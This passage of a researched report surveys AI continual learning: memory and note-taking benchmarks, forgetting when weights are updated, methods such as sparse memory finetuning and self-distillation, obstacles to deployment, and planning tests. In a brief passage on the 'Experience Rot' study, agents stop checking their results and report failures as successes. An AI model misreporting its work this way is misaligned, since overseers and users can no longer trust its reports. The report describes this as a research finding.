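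In NetHack, a better scaffold could also matter more than a newer model. GPT-5.6 with PRO-LONG scored 25.7% in its best first game, while GPT-6 Astra scored 20.6% in its best of five games in the standard setup, which shows the model only its last 16 observations and gives it no tools. Single best games depend a lot on luck, so this is weaker evidence than the averages. Together with Reflexion's programming experiments from 2023, the NetHack results suggest that scaffolds also have an effect outside ARC-AGI-3. But the size of the effect varies enormously, and none of these tests resembles long stretches of office work, such as handling invoices for a month.

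Astra's results on other tests also call for caution. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the same as the model it replaced. It improved on some long office tasks and got worse on others, including banking support. Its eightfold rise on unfamiliar games in the Standard harness therefore came with no overall gain on a broad set of other tests. Either the games measure an ability that those tests don't, or much of the new skill is specific to games.

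ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. It describes the benchmark as having a "tightly bounded scope and format", with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful experiment can settle a question. In business, by contrast, a supplier may accept a late payment in March and complain about one in April. The player also has to discover each game's goal, but finishing a level confirms that the player has found it, and the player never has to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing.

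The score also leaves out most of what the model learned beforehand. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for this prior learning, but the action count begins only when the game starts. A tester from San Francisco may have played a few hundred video games. Astra's training could have included descriptions of nearly all of them, and perhaps many thousands of practice puzzles like these. Astra needed less experience within each game than a typical person did, which is remarkable, but the score doesn't measure how much experience it needed to become that quick.

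## Whether notes and retrieval can stand in for learning

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent's notes helped it finish the game it was playing. An employer also wants the invoice assistant to handle April's invoices better because of what happened in March. Lambert expects good records and long context windows to be enough for that, while Patel doubts that notes can replace practice. Since mid-2026, researchers have had better tests of this, in which they give agents long series of related tasks and measure whether they improve.

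### Measuring what experience adds

A high score doesn't show that an agent has learned anything, because it may have been just as good on the first day. A rising score doesn't show it either, since the later tasks may be easier. The remedy is to run the same system twice on the same tasks, once with its memory and once with the memory wiped before every task. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference gain:

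gain = score with experience − score without experience

Suppose two assistants each process the same 100 invoices in April.

| | Correct with March's notes | Correct without them | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0% |
| Assistant B | 70 | 50 | 20 | 40% |

A company should hire assistant A, but A learned nothing from March. Assistant B could have improved by 50 invoices and improved by 20, or 40% of the possible gain. Asawa and colleagues use this percentage, called the normalised gain, to compare tasks scored on different scales. They borrowed the measure from research on physics teaching.

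Gain can also be misleading. One task asks the agent to estimate survival rates for patients with a fictional disease. GPT-5.4, given its whole history, earned the highest score of the twelve systems, 0.96, with a gain of −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest score, −0.78, and the largest gain, 0.80. It had scored −1.58 without its notes, so the notes mostly made up for a weakness that the other systems didn't have.

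### Six jobs with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench has 301 tasks in six series. Each series has hidden regularities that an agent can discover only by doing the tasks. Two or three experts in the field checked that the tasks were realistic and learnable.

In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher if the agent used fewer queries. An agent that remembers how the tables work can soon answer with one query. After question 20, the researchers alter the database, for example by adding a new price column and leaving the outdated one in place.

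The other series involve fixing bugs in two code libraries, mapping radio transmitters, forecasting furniture sales, playing poker against opponents with fixed habits, and making the survival estimates.

The simplest system keeps the full record of earlier tasks in the context window and relies on in-context learning. In the notepad system, the model keeps its own page of notes. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook after each task. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keep one long conversation and compact it as it grows. In the table, 0 is the score of GPT-5.4 with no memory, and 100 is the maximum.

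| Model | Memory | Score | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full record | 22.3 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full record | 20.1 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
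| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Systems built to manage memory brought no clear benefit, which is a safer conclusion than Asawa and colleagues' claim that plain in-context learning outperforms them. The scores support their claim, but on gain Mem0 tied with the full record for GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are wide (±5.9 and ±9.1 points). The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, has slightly different figures and puts Mem0 ahead, at 22.4% to 18.9%. ACE cost more than three times as much as keeping the full record and gained less than half as much.

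The best system captured only about a quarter of the possible gain. Nobody yet knows how much a person would capture, because Snorkel is still working on human baselines. The leaderboard had no entry for a Claude Fable or GPT-6 model in late November 2026, so these results cover models from spring 2026 and earlier.

The full record has an advantage here because the longest series has only 120 short tasks. It would lose that advantage in a longer job, since the record of a year of office work would not fit in the context window.

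Results also differ widely between jobs, which the averages don't show. In the radio series, transmitters stop transmitting for long stretches, and the agent gets credit for remembering that they exist. GPT-5.4 scored 46 out of 90 with its full record, compared with 20 without memory. In the sales series, the company deletes each year's figures, so saving them is useful. Sonnet 4.6 scored 10.1 out of 12 with a notepad, compared with 4.3 without.

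In poker, the same model won 115 big blinds over 120 hands with the same kind of notepad, 317 with no memory and 340 with the full record (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). The opponent's style changes four times during the series, so notes about one style may have misled the model against the next. Asawa and colleagues estimate that an expert who knew each opponent's habits would win about 1,140.

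Memory therefore seems to help most when the agent lacks a fact or a set of figures, and much less when it has to form a judgement from many examples. This supports Lambert on jobs where most of the context is facts. It also partly supports Patel, because reading an opponent is closer to what his video editor does.

A low gain can also mean that little from the earlier tasks was useful in the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary series of tasks with series built so that solutions, evidence or procedures from early tasks would be useful later. The ordinary series hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. Gains there were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents worse. In the purpose-built series, the designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new things. A company considering such an assistant should therefore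 ask how similar its work is from week to week.

### A board game played again and again

Getting better at a complicated skill is a harder test than remembering where the price column is. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tests this kind of improvement with Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness. Agents play the same five-day opening many times, trying to achieve as many of 21 objectives as they can. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agents have the rulebook, can look up any card and may keep notes, and only their last few playthroughs count. The test resembles Patel's saxophone story quite closely, because compaction keeps clearing the context window and the notes are the only dependable record of what happened before.

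Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gave the first results on 1 July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 10 to 30 playthroughs, and all stayed far below the 20 objectives one experienced player reached. Newer models outscored those of a year earlier only because they started out better.

Much of the trouble came from a rule about fatigue. A player's deck of cards represents health, remaining time and available moves all at once. Fatigue removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when it runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round and got about eight rounds. The models also experimented very little. Players build a new deck before each playthrough, and the best deck might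 score twice as much as the worst. Every model used its favourite of the 32 basic types in at least half of its practice games, even though it had nothing to lose by trying another.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. This suggested that poor note-taking was not the whole problem, since the models did little better with an expert's notes than with their own. Epoch AI later wrote a more specific guide with step-by-step instructions, which raised scores more. So the first guide was part of the problem, although following a list of steps is also easier than applying general advice.

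The July report used one to three runs for each model. On 27 July Epoch AI increased this to at least ten and introduced a learning score, which is a form of gain. The score compares an agent that plays eight practice games before two scored games with an agent that plays only the two scored games. The first learning scores were close to zero or negative, which strengthened the evidence for the original finding.

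Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, praised it as a game but was more critical of it as a test of continual learning. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the auditors found agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. A note that a particular animal attacked on day two is of little use in the next game, while a note that it is usually worth dealing with animals first could help in every game. The auditors also thought the setup understated what the models could do. The results therefore show that these agents didn't learn when they kept notes in this way, but they don't show that language models can't learn from practice.

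In August Epoch AI added results from human players. It had recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out, and paid them for up to 60 hours to play the same version through a text interface. It offered a bonus for reaching 10 objectives, a level it labelled "better than AI". The best human player has now reached all 21. The players had almost exactly the same information as the models, so missing information can't explain the models' low scores. The comparison is less useful for judging how fast people learn, because some of the players already had experience of the game.

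Then GPT-6 Astra produced what Epoch AI calls "a massive spike in performance". Astra had found a card that lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Earlier models had played this card without identifying its full value, and the best human player had used it too. On 22 September Epoch AI banned the card and retested Astra. Several other leading models scored about the same with or without the card.

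Banning the card made sense because the test was meant to measure whether an agent gets better at managing fatigue and planning its travel. Still, changing the rules just after a model has beaten the game looks a little like moving the goalposts, and Epoch AI concedes that it was unfortunate. Employers would also value a worker who found a shortcut like that. But the jump in score doesn't show that Astra learned from practice, because a model that can look up every card might spot the shortcut before its first game.

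The October results did show learning. In one of the test settings, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two to three. Epoch AI has also noticed that more capable models take better notes. These results contradict the headline of 1 July, and the improvement did not require a new kind of memory. Epoch AI now reports that leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best.

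The result also counts against Patel's saxophone argument, at least for this game, because notes written by the player improved later play. It fits Herd's view better, since the same simple notes became more useful as the model got stronger. But the agents were replaying one opening, much as the Reflexion agents of 2023 retried a single task. A better test of general skill would be whether an agent with ten games of notes learns a second, similar card game faster than an agent without notes.

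### When memory makes an agent worse

Notes can also make an agent do worse than one with no memory. *TEPA* (2026), which studies memories of facts that are no longer true, calls this "memory pollution" and uses the score of an agent with no memory as the threshold.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, measured it with 700 tasks in simulated apps for payments, messages, music and notes. In one, the agent has to repay a friend for dinner and looks up the friend's account from a phone number. The agent faced each task six times. After the third time, Ren and Zhang changed the data without telling the agent, for instance by giving the phone number to someone else. They compared the results with runs in which nothing changed.

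| Agent | Success with no change | Success after a silent change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Retrieves its earlier notes | 83.4% | 18.4% |
| Checks a note against current data first | 80.7% | 70.6% |

Memory added 11 points while the world stayed the same but subtracted 50 once it had changed. The agent with notes also sent payments or messages to the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts, compared with one for the agent without notes.

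Better search does not solve this. In another test, Ren and Zhang reworded the requests and mixed 56 tasks in one store. Retrieval found the right note about 97% of the time, but success fell from 92% to 26% after the change because the note was out of date.

The agent in the last row of the table stores its reasons with each answer. A note about paying Harlow would include where the account number came from, and a short program would check that source again before the agent used the note. This takes a few database lookups and no calls to the model. But Ren and Zhang wrote these checks by hand. On 87 tasks of unfamiliar kinds, the model had to write its own, and after a change it succeeded 55.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for an agent with no memory. A check can also miss a change if it covers too little of the data. When the researchers checked only the top few items in a ranked list,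 they missed all 18 cases in which an item from further down had moved to first place.

Ren and Zhang used a fairly small model (27 billion parameters), and a stronger one might rely on its notes less readily. But success seems to make agents less careful. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave six models one to ten tasks with a tool, then changed the tool without telling them. Agents that had succeeded before stopped checking their results and reported failures as successes. When the tool's documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience. Telling an agent to check its result helped, so scaffolds with their own checking steps may avoid some of these failures.

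Agents can also make good notes worse by rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested the common practice of having a model turn its experiences into general lessons and keep rewriting them. In *Useful memories become faulty*, the project's web page, Zhang reports that GPT-5.4 built up lessons from correct solutions to ARC-AGI puzzles and then failed about half of the puzzles it had previously solved with no memory. Each rewrite starts from the last one, so small mistakes in generalising accumulate. Forbidding the model to overwrite old lessons raised its score by 6.8 points, and doing that while also hiding the old lessons as it wrote new ones raised it by 26.8.

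An agent that kept or deleted raw records without drawing lessons from them matched or beat every version that rewrote its notes. Keeping the full record also worked well in Continual Learning Bench, and Fox and colleagues got a similar result with their searchable game log.

Deleting stored facts is also risky. In one *StaleBench* (2026) test, a model compared each new statement with the five most similar stored facts and decided whether to keep, rewrite or delete each stored fact. It deleted facts about people and things unrelated to the new statement. For 13.3% of facts, a search could no longer find any version. The invoice assistant would make a similar mistake if it deleted another supplier's bank details when Harlow changed banks.

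Agents sometimes fail to use the right note even when they have it. On the hardest tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one system's retrieved notes contained the correct, current value in 55 episodes, and the agent ignored it in 25 of them. *STALE* (2026), a set of 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly contradicts something an assistant has stored, found that models can recognise a memory as outdated and still not act on the newer one. They also tend to accept questions that assume the old fact. If the manager asks whether Harlow's payment has gone to "the usual account", the assistant may answer as though that account were still open.

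In Continual Learning Bench, Asawa and colleagues often saw agents cling to early, wrong beliefs even after being told that their answers were incorrect. One forecasting agent instead changed its mind too readily. It decided that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When its score then slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it predicted growth from 321 to 580 over four years. An experienced forecaster would probably have given more weight to the long record of past sales than to the latest score.

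A useful lesson can also do harm when it is applied to the wrong task. Harlow's freight allowance is a useful rule for Harlow's invoices, but it would be expensive if the assistant applied it to every supplier. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gave agents twelve rounds of code repairs in several recurring families. With the stored skills held fixed, changing which tasks could retrieve a skill turned an overall benefit into an overall loss.

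### Whether better setups would change the results

There is good evidence for the auditors' complaint that the board game brings out too little of what models can do, and the complaint applies to other tests of memory too. Epoch AI found that scores depended heavily on when it compacted an agent's history. It tried two settings, and GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the earlier compaction than with the later one, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences amount to about two and a half to three objectives, as much as most leading models gained from eight practice games. Better handling of the history also greatly improved Astra's results in ARC-AGI-3. Asawa and colleagues used default reasoning settings and tested each dedicated memory system with only one to three models, so better combinations may exist.

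In July Epoch AI let the models run code in the board game, and also tried Claude Code and Codex in place of its own simple scaffold, but neither change significantly improved the results. Longer runs of 18 playthroughs also had little effect. The models that learned in October still relied mainly on notes, so the setup had not made learning impossible for the earlier models.

Epoch AI rejected the auditors' suggestion to make agents reorganise their notes regularly, because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it is testing. That seems a little too strict. An instruction to tidy the notes every Friday gives no information about the job, and a company could give it to every agent it uses. The strategy guide is different, because a person had already done the learning for the agent, as with Mowshowitz's saxophone program.

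Newer products may already do better than the systems in these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature in Codex that lets the model search its earlier messages and tool results for details missing from its notes, such as a requirement or a test result. This should help with poor summaries, and perhaps with lessons that nobody recognised as important at the time. The assistant still couldn't use it to find out that a supplier has changed banks, because the earlier messages contain the same old account number as the notes.

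## Whether a deployed model can keep learning in its weights

The agents in these memory tests had fixed weights, so anything they learned had to go into notes or stay in the context window. Notes work better for facts, such as Harlow's bank details, than for a clerk's sense that an invoice is forged. Sutton thinks experience belongs in the network itself. Developers already change a model's weights after training for each new version, but they struggle to make many small changes, each from a little new material, without damaging what the model could already do.

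### How learning one task damages another

Suppose a tiny network predicts how many days a delivery will take. Its first input, x₁, is 1 if the goods come by road, and its second, x₂, is 1 if the supplier is local. The prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1. Harlow Paper is local and delivers by road, so the network predicts two days, which is right.

The network now has to learn about a distant supplier that delivers by road in three days. It predicts one day, an error of 2. Ordinary training changes each weight by α × error × input, so with α at 0.5, w₁ rises to 2, while w₂ stays at 1 because its input was 0. The prediction for the new supplier improves from one day to two. But the prediction for Harlow also uses w₁, so it rises from two days to three. By the time the network correctly predicts three days for the new supplier, it predicts four for Harlow.

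Weights of 3 and −1 would work for both suppliers, but training on the new one alone can't find them, because the new examples contain no information about Harlow. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. More generally, a small training step on a new task raises the error on an old one if the two tasks pull the shared weights in opposite directions. If the model's answers on the old task were already perfect, as here, any change to them makes them worse.

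The simplest remedy is replay, mixing old examples in with the new ones. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) describes experiments in which models of up to 10 billion parameters absorbed large new bodies of text this way with almost no loss. Replay suits an occasional large update, but it is less practical for an assistant that learns every day, because the store of old material to rehearse keeps growing.

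Without such protection, language models forget. Hou and colleagues cite one study in which knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on, and another in which models also lost some of their safety training and ability to follow instructions. Some of the knowledge may not really be lost, since a third study found that models still had some of it but had stopped applying it properly.

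Networks can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative for every example, its output and gradient are always zero, and further training can't change it. As these units accumulate, the network has fewer units left that can learn.

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues developed with Sutton, deals with this by estimating how much each unit contributes to the network's output and occasionally resetting the least useful ones to new random weights. The best-known tests used image classifiers and simulated robots, so they show little about language models. Resetting a unit also doesn't protect what the other units have stored. The resets alone are therefore not enough to support Sutton's confidence that forgetting can be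 cured.

### Updating only a few memory slots

If forgetting happens because tasks share weights, one solution is to change only weights that other tasks seldom use. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one layer of a language model with a pool of a million memory slots. For each token, the model runs four parallel searches, each retrieving a few dozen slots, and combines their contents. The slots are ordinary trainable weights, but any one piece of text uses only a tiny fraction of them.

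Some slots help with nearly everything, such as grammar, so the method has to avoid changing them. It gives each slot i that the new text uses a score:

score = (slot i's share of all lookups) × log[(B + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

B is a set of 1,000 batches of general text, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that also used slot i. A slot that receives 2% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 batches scores zero, because log(1) = 0. A slot that receives 0.5% of the lookups but appears in nine of the batches scores about 0.023. Training then changes the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main experiment, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

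Lin and colleagues taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then tested it on separate general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. With sparse updates the score fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other two methods. Choosing slots only by how often the new text used them, without comparing that with how often general text did, caused more forgetting.

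This is a large improvement, but an 11% loss after 1,000 facts could still be serious. If every further thousand facts cut the score by another 11%, the model would keep about 31% of its original score after ten thousand. Finding out whether the loss levels off instead would take a much longer experiment. The model also had its memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and again reports minimal forgetting, in tests where full fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning. In both papers, the models mostly learn facts, which an assistant could also keep in a file.

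### Training a model on its own outputs

Another approach is to train the model on examples close to the answers it already gives. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B. The model gives A 60% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and strengthens the right ones, which moves it towards 86% A and 14% B. Fine-tuning on a textbook that always gives B moves it towards 100% B. Both models would then always be right, but the second would have changed much more.

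Researchers measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of q × log(q/p) over the possible answers, where p is an answer's old probability and q is its new one. The divergence is 0.36 for the first model and 2.3 for the second. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds the solution with the smallest divergence.

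They also found that this divergence predicts forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, trying dozens of settings. Reinforcement learning barely changed its scores on unrelated tests, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities. The divergence on the new task (measured from the old model to the new one, the reverse of the calculation above) explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment it explained 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

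In the image experiment they also worked out which correct labels would keep the model closest to its original behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of training data seems to matter more than the algorithm. This suggests another explanation for Lin's result. Sparse updates may work mainly because they leave the model's other answers unchanged, and less because they change few weights.

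Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, though, and a finance manager is more likely to show the assistant how to do something properly. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such demonstrations into suitable training data by using one model in two roles:

1. The "student" is the model with only the task in its context window. It writes an answer.
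2. The "teacher" is the same model with an expert's worked example added. For each token of the student's answer, it gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

For a task x and a worked example c, the loss is KL(π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c)), where π is the model's probability distribution. In practice, the divergence in the opposite direction worked best. The method depends on in-context learning, because the model must perform better with the example, as the teacher, than without it, as the student. On a tool-use test, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 42% of the tasks by itself and all of them when shown a relevant example.

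That model then learned to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine, one after another, and kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to another. In a separate test, the model learned about natural disasters of 2025 from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. It got every detail right on 89% of questions, and scored 98% on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. After ordinary fine-tuning, both figures were 80%.

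A model with unchanged weights scored 91% when given the right article with each question, and 100% on the indirect questions. For plain facts, then, learning in the weights did no better than looking them up, as Lambert would expect. The argument for changing the weights has to rest on learning skills, or on situations where the assistant wouldn't know what to look up.

Self-distillation also worked better on larger models. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion parameters, but four points better on one with 7 billion and seven points better on one with 14 billion. The method takes about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and models still forget some of what they had learned. Results on reasoning models are less clear. One such model's accuracy on medical questions rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, but *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation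 for Thinking Models* (2026) examines cases in which self-distillation fails on such models. Shenfeld and colleagues have not yet extended the method to ordinary user conversations, which are most of what a deployed assistant would have to learn from.

### Fast layers, slow layers and "sleep"

An ordinary language model adapts at once to the text in its context window, but its weights never change. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, add speeds in between. They replace certain layers with a chain of blocks, each with its own schedule. Block ℓ collects corrections for C_ℓ steps and then applies them all at once:

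new weights = old weights − Σ (learning rate × gradient), summed over the last C_ℓ steps

One block might change every thousand tokens and another every hundred thousand. The fast block can quickly learn a new supplier's habits. If learning about later suppliers overwrites them, the slower block may still retain something useful.

Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to this design and trained them on a further 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to sort text into categories that arrived in stages, including 77 kinds of banking query, and outperformed several other continual-learning methods. In another test, models studied two languages they hardly knew, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model using ordinary in-context learning lost most of what it had gained, while one with three speeds translated almost as well as if it had studied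 each language separately.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adds an offline stage. Before a fast block changes, the software calculates the change without applying it and adds a small set of new weights to a slower block. It trains only these new weights until the changed model behaves like the unchanged one. Then it applies the change and clears the temporary weights that earlier rounds added to the fast block. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts, and training rewards it for texts that improve a copy of itself.

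They tested the full procedure on 200 encyclopedia passages and 974 questions, which the model had to answer without seeing the passages again. It scored 46.2%, compared with 31.9% before training and 43.2% for SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training material. Without dreaming it scored 36.2%, so most of the gain came from the practice texts. The model trained on all 200 passages in a single round, so this test doesn't show what would happen over many rounds. On a puzzle test the margin over SEAL was larger, 80% to 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles.

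### How far this is from months of work

| Method | Size of language model | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory updates | 1.3 billion parameters | 1,000 facts, or 1,824 short passages, one at a time |
| Reinforcement learning on its own outputs | 3 billion | One new task |
| Self-distillation | 7 billion (14 billion for a single skill) | Three skills in turn |
| Layers at different speeds | 3 and 8 billion | Up to 150 categories in stages; two languages in turn |
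| "Sleep" | 1 to 8 billion | Two languages in turn; 200 passages in one round |

If the invoice assistant made one update for each of 100 invoices a day, it would pass the longest of these sequences, 1,824 updates, on its nineteenth working day. After six months, it would have made more than 12,000. The corrections it learned from would also be messier than trivia or textbook chemistry, because some would be wrong and others would apply to only one supplier.

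Forgetting in larger models is hard to predict. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, while *RL's Razor* cites research in which larger models and more training data made networks more robust. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal acknowledge that nobody knows whether their law holds for the largest models. Self-distillation worked better in larger models, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from three models and one subject.

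### Keeping some things outside the weights

A deployed assistant can keep some of what it learns outside its weights. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that has working and long-term memory, much like CoALA, but also keeps training its core model. The system stores new experience in long-term memory at once, and the model can then use it through in-context learning. Now and then, while idle, the system replays stored experience and trains the core model on the parts that should last.

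They argue that neither updating the model's weights nor attaching a memory to a fixed model is adequate alone. Frequent changes to the weights cause forgetting and can make training unstable. An attached memory either keeps growing or has to discard information, and the fixed model can't adapt if the work changes fundamentally. Some designs use a second neural network as the memory, but that network can forget too.

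For the invoice assistant, this would mean keeping Harlow's account number in a file, where one edit can replace it, and training the core model on many examples of forged invoices. Self-distillation seems well suited to that training, since the assistant with its notes could be the teacher and the assistant without them could be the student, which would learn to recognize forgeries without the notes.

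The proposal is untested, and it doesn't specify how the assistant should decide what to store, what to train on and when. Agents handled similar decisions badly in the experiments with notes. A wrong lesson is easier to find and delete in a file than in the weights, so an assistant should probably test a lesson on later work before training on it.

### The argument that known techniques may be enough

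*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from around the start of 2026, argues that AI could improve suddenly once developers connect two abilities that models already have, broad knowledge from training and in-context learning. Amodei relies on the same two abilities. Models still need a way to transfer what they learn in the context window into their weights. If existing research provides one and it works in large models, the path to general intelligence may be shorter than many people expect. The essay compares such a sudden improvement with the faster progress that followed reasoning training in late 2024.

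The essay's main evidence is the multi-speed design and its predecessor Titans, which adds a small network that updates its own weights as it reads. But the largest Titans model had 760 million parameters. The largest model built from scratch with the later design had 1.3 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter version was a converted Llama model. Most of the argument depends on scaling, which the essay describes as uncertain.

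One reply to the essay says that models lack data on learning from experience. They train on books and documents, which seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and doing better next time. A model with a suitable design might still learn poorly on the job because it has had so little practice at it. Training environments could supply some of that practice by giving a model a long series of related jobs and rewarding it for improving.

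The argument for an overhang is plausible, and stronger for self-distillation than for Titans. Self-distillation works on ordinary models and improves as in-context learning does, and laboratories already train their largest models on the models' own outputs. But laboratories have strong reason to try these methods, and a year or more after the first papers, they still seem to be selling models with fixed weights. Either the methods work less well in large models, or something other than learning is keeping laboratories from deploying them.

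### Why products still have fixed weights

The essay states that no frontier model could learn in its weights from use. This was probably still true of products on sale in late 2026. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's experimental memory feature as searching earlier messages, and Patel still lists missing learning abilities as a weakness of current models. Every user of a new version gets the same weights, and the corrections an assistant receives during the day don't improve it overnight.

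Cost is one obstacle. A server can read a model's weights from memory once and use them to answer many people at the same time, which makes each answer much cheaper. Giving each user different weights would lose most of that saving. Storage would be expensive too. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so separate copies for a million users would need 16 million gigabytes. The essay therefore predicts that the first products will share one set of updates among many users, or serve companies that would pay for a model trained on their own code and documents. In a reply to the essay, Herd suggested storing each new skill in a small removable add-on, but wasn't sure how well this would work.

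Continued learning also makes testing harder, because laboratories test a particular version of a model before they release it, and an update can make the results out of date. If 10,000 companies updated their assistants every night, there would be 10,000 untested models each morning. Since further training can weaken a model's safety training, the laboratory couldn't assume that the original results still applied. Measuring the KL divergence after each update would give a warning with little extra work, because it needs only examples of the new task. But KL divergence left 29% of the variation in language models' forgetting unexplained, so a developer would also need to repeat the important safety tests and keep the previous weights in case the update went wrong.

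Privacy may be the hardest problem for updates that users share. If a supplier asks a company to delete its records, the company can delete the files, but it has no simple way to find every weight that those records affected. A shared model might also reveal one customer's prices to another. Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*, address part of this problem with a separate neural memory that takes instructions in plain English. A clinic could tell it to use phone calls to learn when a nurse should involve a doctor, but to ignore the drug doses mentioned. In their tests, it followed instructions to ignore information better than systems that kept the text and searched it. A company handling medical or financial records would need a stronger guarantee. For now, the safest way to keep a private detail out of the weights is to remove it before training.

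## Whether planning and self-monitoring need components of their own

Learning may require changes to the model itself, but developers can add planning from outside, because planning programs have existed for decades. LeCun's design assigns planning to separate modules, but a model trained to reason before it answers may already plan in its own text. Formal puzzles are a good way to test this, since a program can check every step of a plan.

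### From renamed blocks to competition problems

Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University ran the best-known early tests of planning in language models in 2023 and 2024. In Blocksworld, one of their puzzles, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. The researchers then disguised the puzzle by changing its vocabulary, so that picking up a block became "attack" and stacking it became "overcome". A conventional planning program would solve both versions equally easily, but GPT-4 solved almost none of the disguised problems. The researchers concluded that language models were recalling familiar patterns and could not plan. Late in 2024 they tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which solved about 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones.

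Those puzzles had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, and later added results for 2026 models. The models had no tools. In the disguised version of the tasks, random strings replaced every name.

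| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

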